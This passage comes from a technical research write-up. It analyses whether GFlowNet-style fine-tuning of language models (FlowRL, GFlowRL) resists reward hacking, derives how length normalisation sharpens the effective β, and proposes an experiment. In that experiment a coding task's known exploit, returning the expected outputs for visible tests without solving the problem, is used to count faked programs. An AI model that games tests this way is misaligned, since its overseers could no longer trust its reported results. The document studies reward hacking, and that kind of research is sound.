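2·[ log Z + log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) − β·r̂(y) ] · ∇log π(y)

Average this over answers that the model has just written. The part containing log Z becomes

2·log Z · Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = 2·log Z · ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

because the probabilities add up to one whatever the model's weights are. A wrong value of log Z therefore makes individual updates noisier without changing their average direction. Dividing by length makes this only approximately true, since log Z then has a small influence on how long the answers are. Reusing slightly old answers makes it less exact too.

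The remaining average update is the same as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so FlowRL with noise is roughly a KL-penalized maximizer. With the 7B model, it did as well as FlowRL and better than PPO and GRPO, which makes it hard to attribute FlowRL's lead over PPO and GRPO to sampling. With the 32B model, however, noise lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 44.7%, so the learned value may have helped there by steadying the updates.

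Training details generally seem to matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues also tested a close relative of TBA's loss, which estimates log Z from each batch, and it reached an accuracy of only 25.3% with the 7B model. In theory, these losses have much the same target, yet their accuracy ranged from 25.3% to 40.9%.

### Dividing by length makes the target much sharper

The division by length in FlowRL's loss has a larger effect on the target than the choice of β. The following is a derivation from the published loss, not an experimental result. Setting the expression in brackets to zero gives

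π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( L·( β·r̂(y) − log Z ) )

If all answers to a prompt have the same length, the part with log Z is the same for every answer, so

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( β·L·r̂(y) )

The effective β is the stated β times the length of the answer in tokens. Liu and colleagues derive the same result for GFlowRL. With FlowRL's β of 15, the effective β is 15,000 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 123,000 for one of 8,192 tokens, the longest FlowRL allows.

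This hardly matters for pass/fail rewards. If half the answers in a group pass, the standardized rewards of a pass and a fail differ by 2. Even at the stated β of 15, the target multiplies the odds of a passing answer by e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, so it excludes nearly all failures.

With a learned reward model, it would matter a great deal. Suppose one answer scores 0.01 standard deviations above another because of a small error in the proxy. At β = 15, the error raises that answer's probability relative to the other by 16%. At an effective β of 15,000, the error makes it about 10⁶⁵ times as likely, so a model that reached this target would behave almost exactly like an unrestrained maximizer. The worst-case guarantee for tilted distributions would then cover an error on a one-in-a-million answer only up to about 0.001 standard deviations.

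Differences in length distort the target further. Suppose 10% of the base model's answers are correct and 1,000 tokens long, another 10% are correct and 2,000 tokens long, and the rest are wrong. The zero-loss distribution gives the longer correct answers 73% of the probability and the shorter ones 27%, despite their equal rewards. An ordinary tilted distribution would keep them equally likely. The same distortion would weaken a sampler's protection when cheats and honest answers earn the same reward, unless they were about equally long. Liu and colleagues regard the distortion as mild because answers to the same prompt usually vary only modestly in length.

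Short training probably never reaches such a target. In Zhu and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results, the base model solved 49.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. An exact sampler of the tilted distribution, even at the stated β, would solve nearly all of those every time, but FlowRL's average was 37.4%. These problems were new, so the training loss had never applied to them directly, but the model clearly hadn't learned to behave like its target in general.

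Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in an artificial task where the target was a mixture of three bell curves in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, a typical length for this kind of training, FlowRL's samples were spread almost uniformly and missed the three peaks. GRPO had concentrated on one peak, while GFlowRL covered several. GFlowRL also scored higher in mathematics with its limit on large mismatches (40.9%) than without it (37.0%), even though the limit slows the model's movement toward its target.

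Readers can therefore infer little from the stated β about how strongly either method optimizes its reward. The exact target is far sharper than they would expect from β, but training may produce a model that falls well short of that sharpness.

### GFlowNets with less reliable rewards

Researchers were training language models to match a distribution defined by a reward before GFlowNet fine-tuning existed. Korbak and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with reinforcement learning, and Go and colleagues (2023) studied how the choice of divergence affects the match.

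Some later GFlowNet projects use rewards that can more easily be wrong. *GFlowPO* (2026) trains a model to write prompts that improve another model's answers. Its original reward included the probability the second model assigned to the correct answers in the training set, much like the reward in the arithmetic experiment. This probability was only weakly correlated with test accuracy on most tasks. The researchers replaced it with a better proxy, the number of training questions answered correctly, instead of relying on the sampler to withstand the errors in the original reward.

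*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* reports mode collapse in GFlowNet-tuned language models. It combines a base model's probability with a task score, which for molecules is a drug-likeness formula called QED. QED is only a proxy for a useful drug, so a model that collapses could lose the protection that a varied batch of molecules provides.

Research on image models sometimes treats resistance to reward hacking as an established property of GFlowNets. *EraseFlow* (2025), which uses GFlowNets to remove unwanted concepts from image generators, infers this resistance from their giving more probability to routes that lead to high rewards. The inference doesn't hold, because an overrated image also has a high reward, and the routes to it get more probability too.

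Other projects lack a suitable comparison or leave it for later. *Proof Flow* (2024) applies GFlowNet fine-tuning to formal proofs and mainly compares it with supervised fine-tuning; a comparison with PPO is still in preparation. *GDPO* (2024) adapts GFlowNet training to learn from pairs of answers, as DPO does. Learned preferences are more promising than mathematics for testing reward hacking, because they can reward style or confidence as well as quality.

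### How to test the claim directly

A coding task with a known exploit would make cheating easy to count. Each prompt could ask for a function and show ten tests. The proxy reward would be the share of these tests the code passes, and the true reward would be the share of hidden tests it passes. The exploit would be to recognise the visible inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the problem. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a simpler task of this kind, with multiple-choice questions that sometimes contain a hint. When there is a hint, the proxy rewards the hinted answer, while the true reward always requires the correct one. The researchers measure the rate of hacking separately.

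All runs should start from the same base model, which should already cheat occasionally so that the expected result is easy to calculate. Suppose it fakes 1% of its programs, fakes pass every visible test, and honest programs pass half of them. The exact tilted distribution would then contain the following shares of fakes:

| β | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 1% | 11% | 60% | 95% |

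Real programs would vary more, but researchers could estimate the true shares without any training by drawing many answers from the base model and weighting each by exp(β × proxy reward). This would show what a perfect sampler does.

One group of runs would use trajectory balance and another reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, both with the same β. The sampler's loss should use raw rewards, without dividing by length. If training is unstable without that division, the researchers could keep it and shrink β to compensate. For an effective β of 5 with answers of 1,000 tokens, they would set the stated β to 0.005. A third group, with no KL penalty, would show how much of any difference comes from the penalty.

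Both methods also need access to the same demonstrations, which they may not have had in the arithmetic experiment. Every method could start from a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Further runs could add the same stored answers to training for both the sampler and path consistency learning. Some of these runs should include fake answers that use the exploit, to check whether a sampler avoids it only because such answers rarely appear in its training.

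At regular intervals, the researchers would record the proxy reward, the true reward, the share of fakes and the KL divergence, calculated from the two models' probabilities instead of perplexity. They should score single random answers instead of votes, and compare the methods both at equal KL divergence and at equal proxy reward. A method that moves efficiently toward the tilted distribution gets more proxy reward for a given KL divergence, and it may also produce more fakes.

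The experiment would need more than a few runs per method, because a single run may miss the exploit entirely. If each run has an even chance of discovering it, three runs will all miss it one time in eight, and ten runs about one time in a thousand.

The results would strongly support the claim for samplers if the GFlowNet had a higher true reward and fewer fakes than the KL-penalized maximizer in both comparisons, and kept that advantage when its stored answers included fakes. If the two methods gave similar curves and only the unpenalized maximizer did worse, the KL penalty would explain the difference. If the GFlowNet produced far fewer fakes than the weighted answers from the base model, it would have missed its target, and its advantage might disappear with longer training. The GFlowNet could also do worse than the maximizer because it matches the target more closely, since a perfect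 match at β = 15 would mean faking 95% of the programs.
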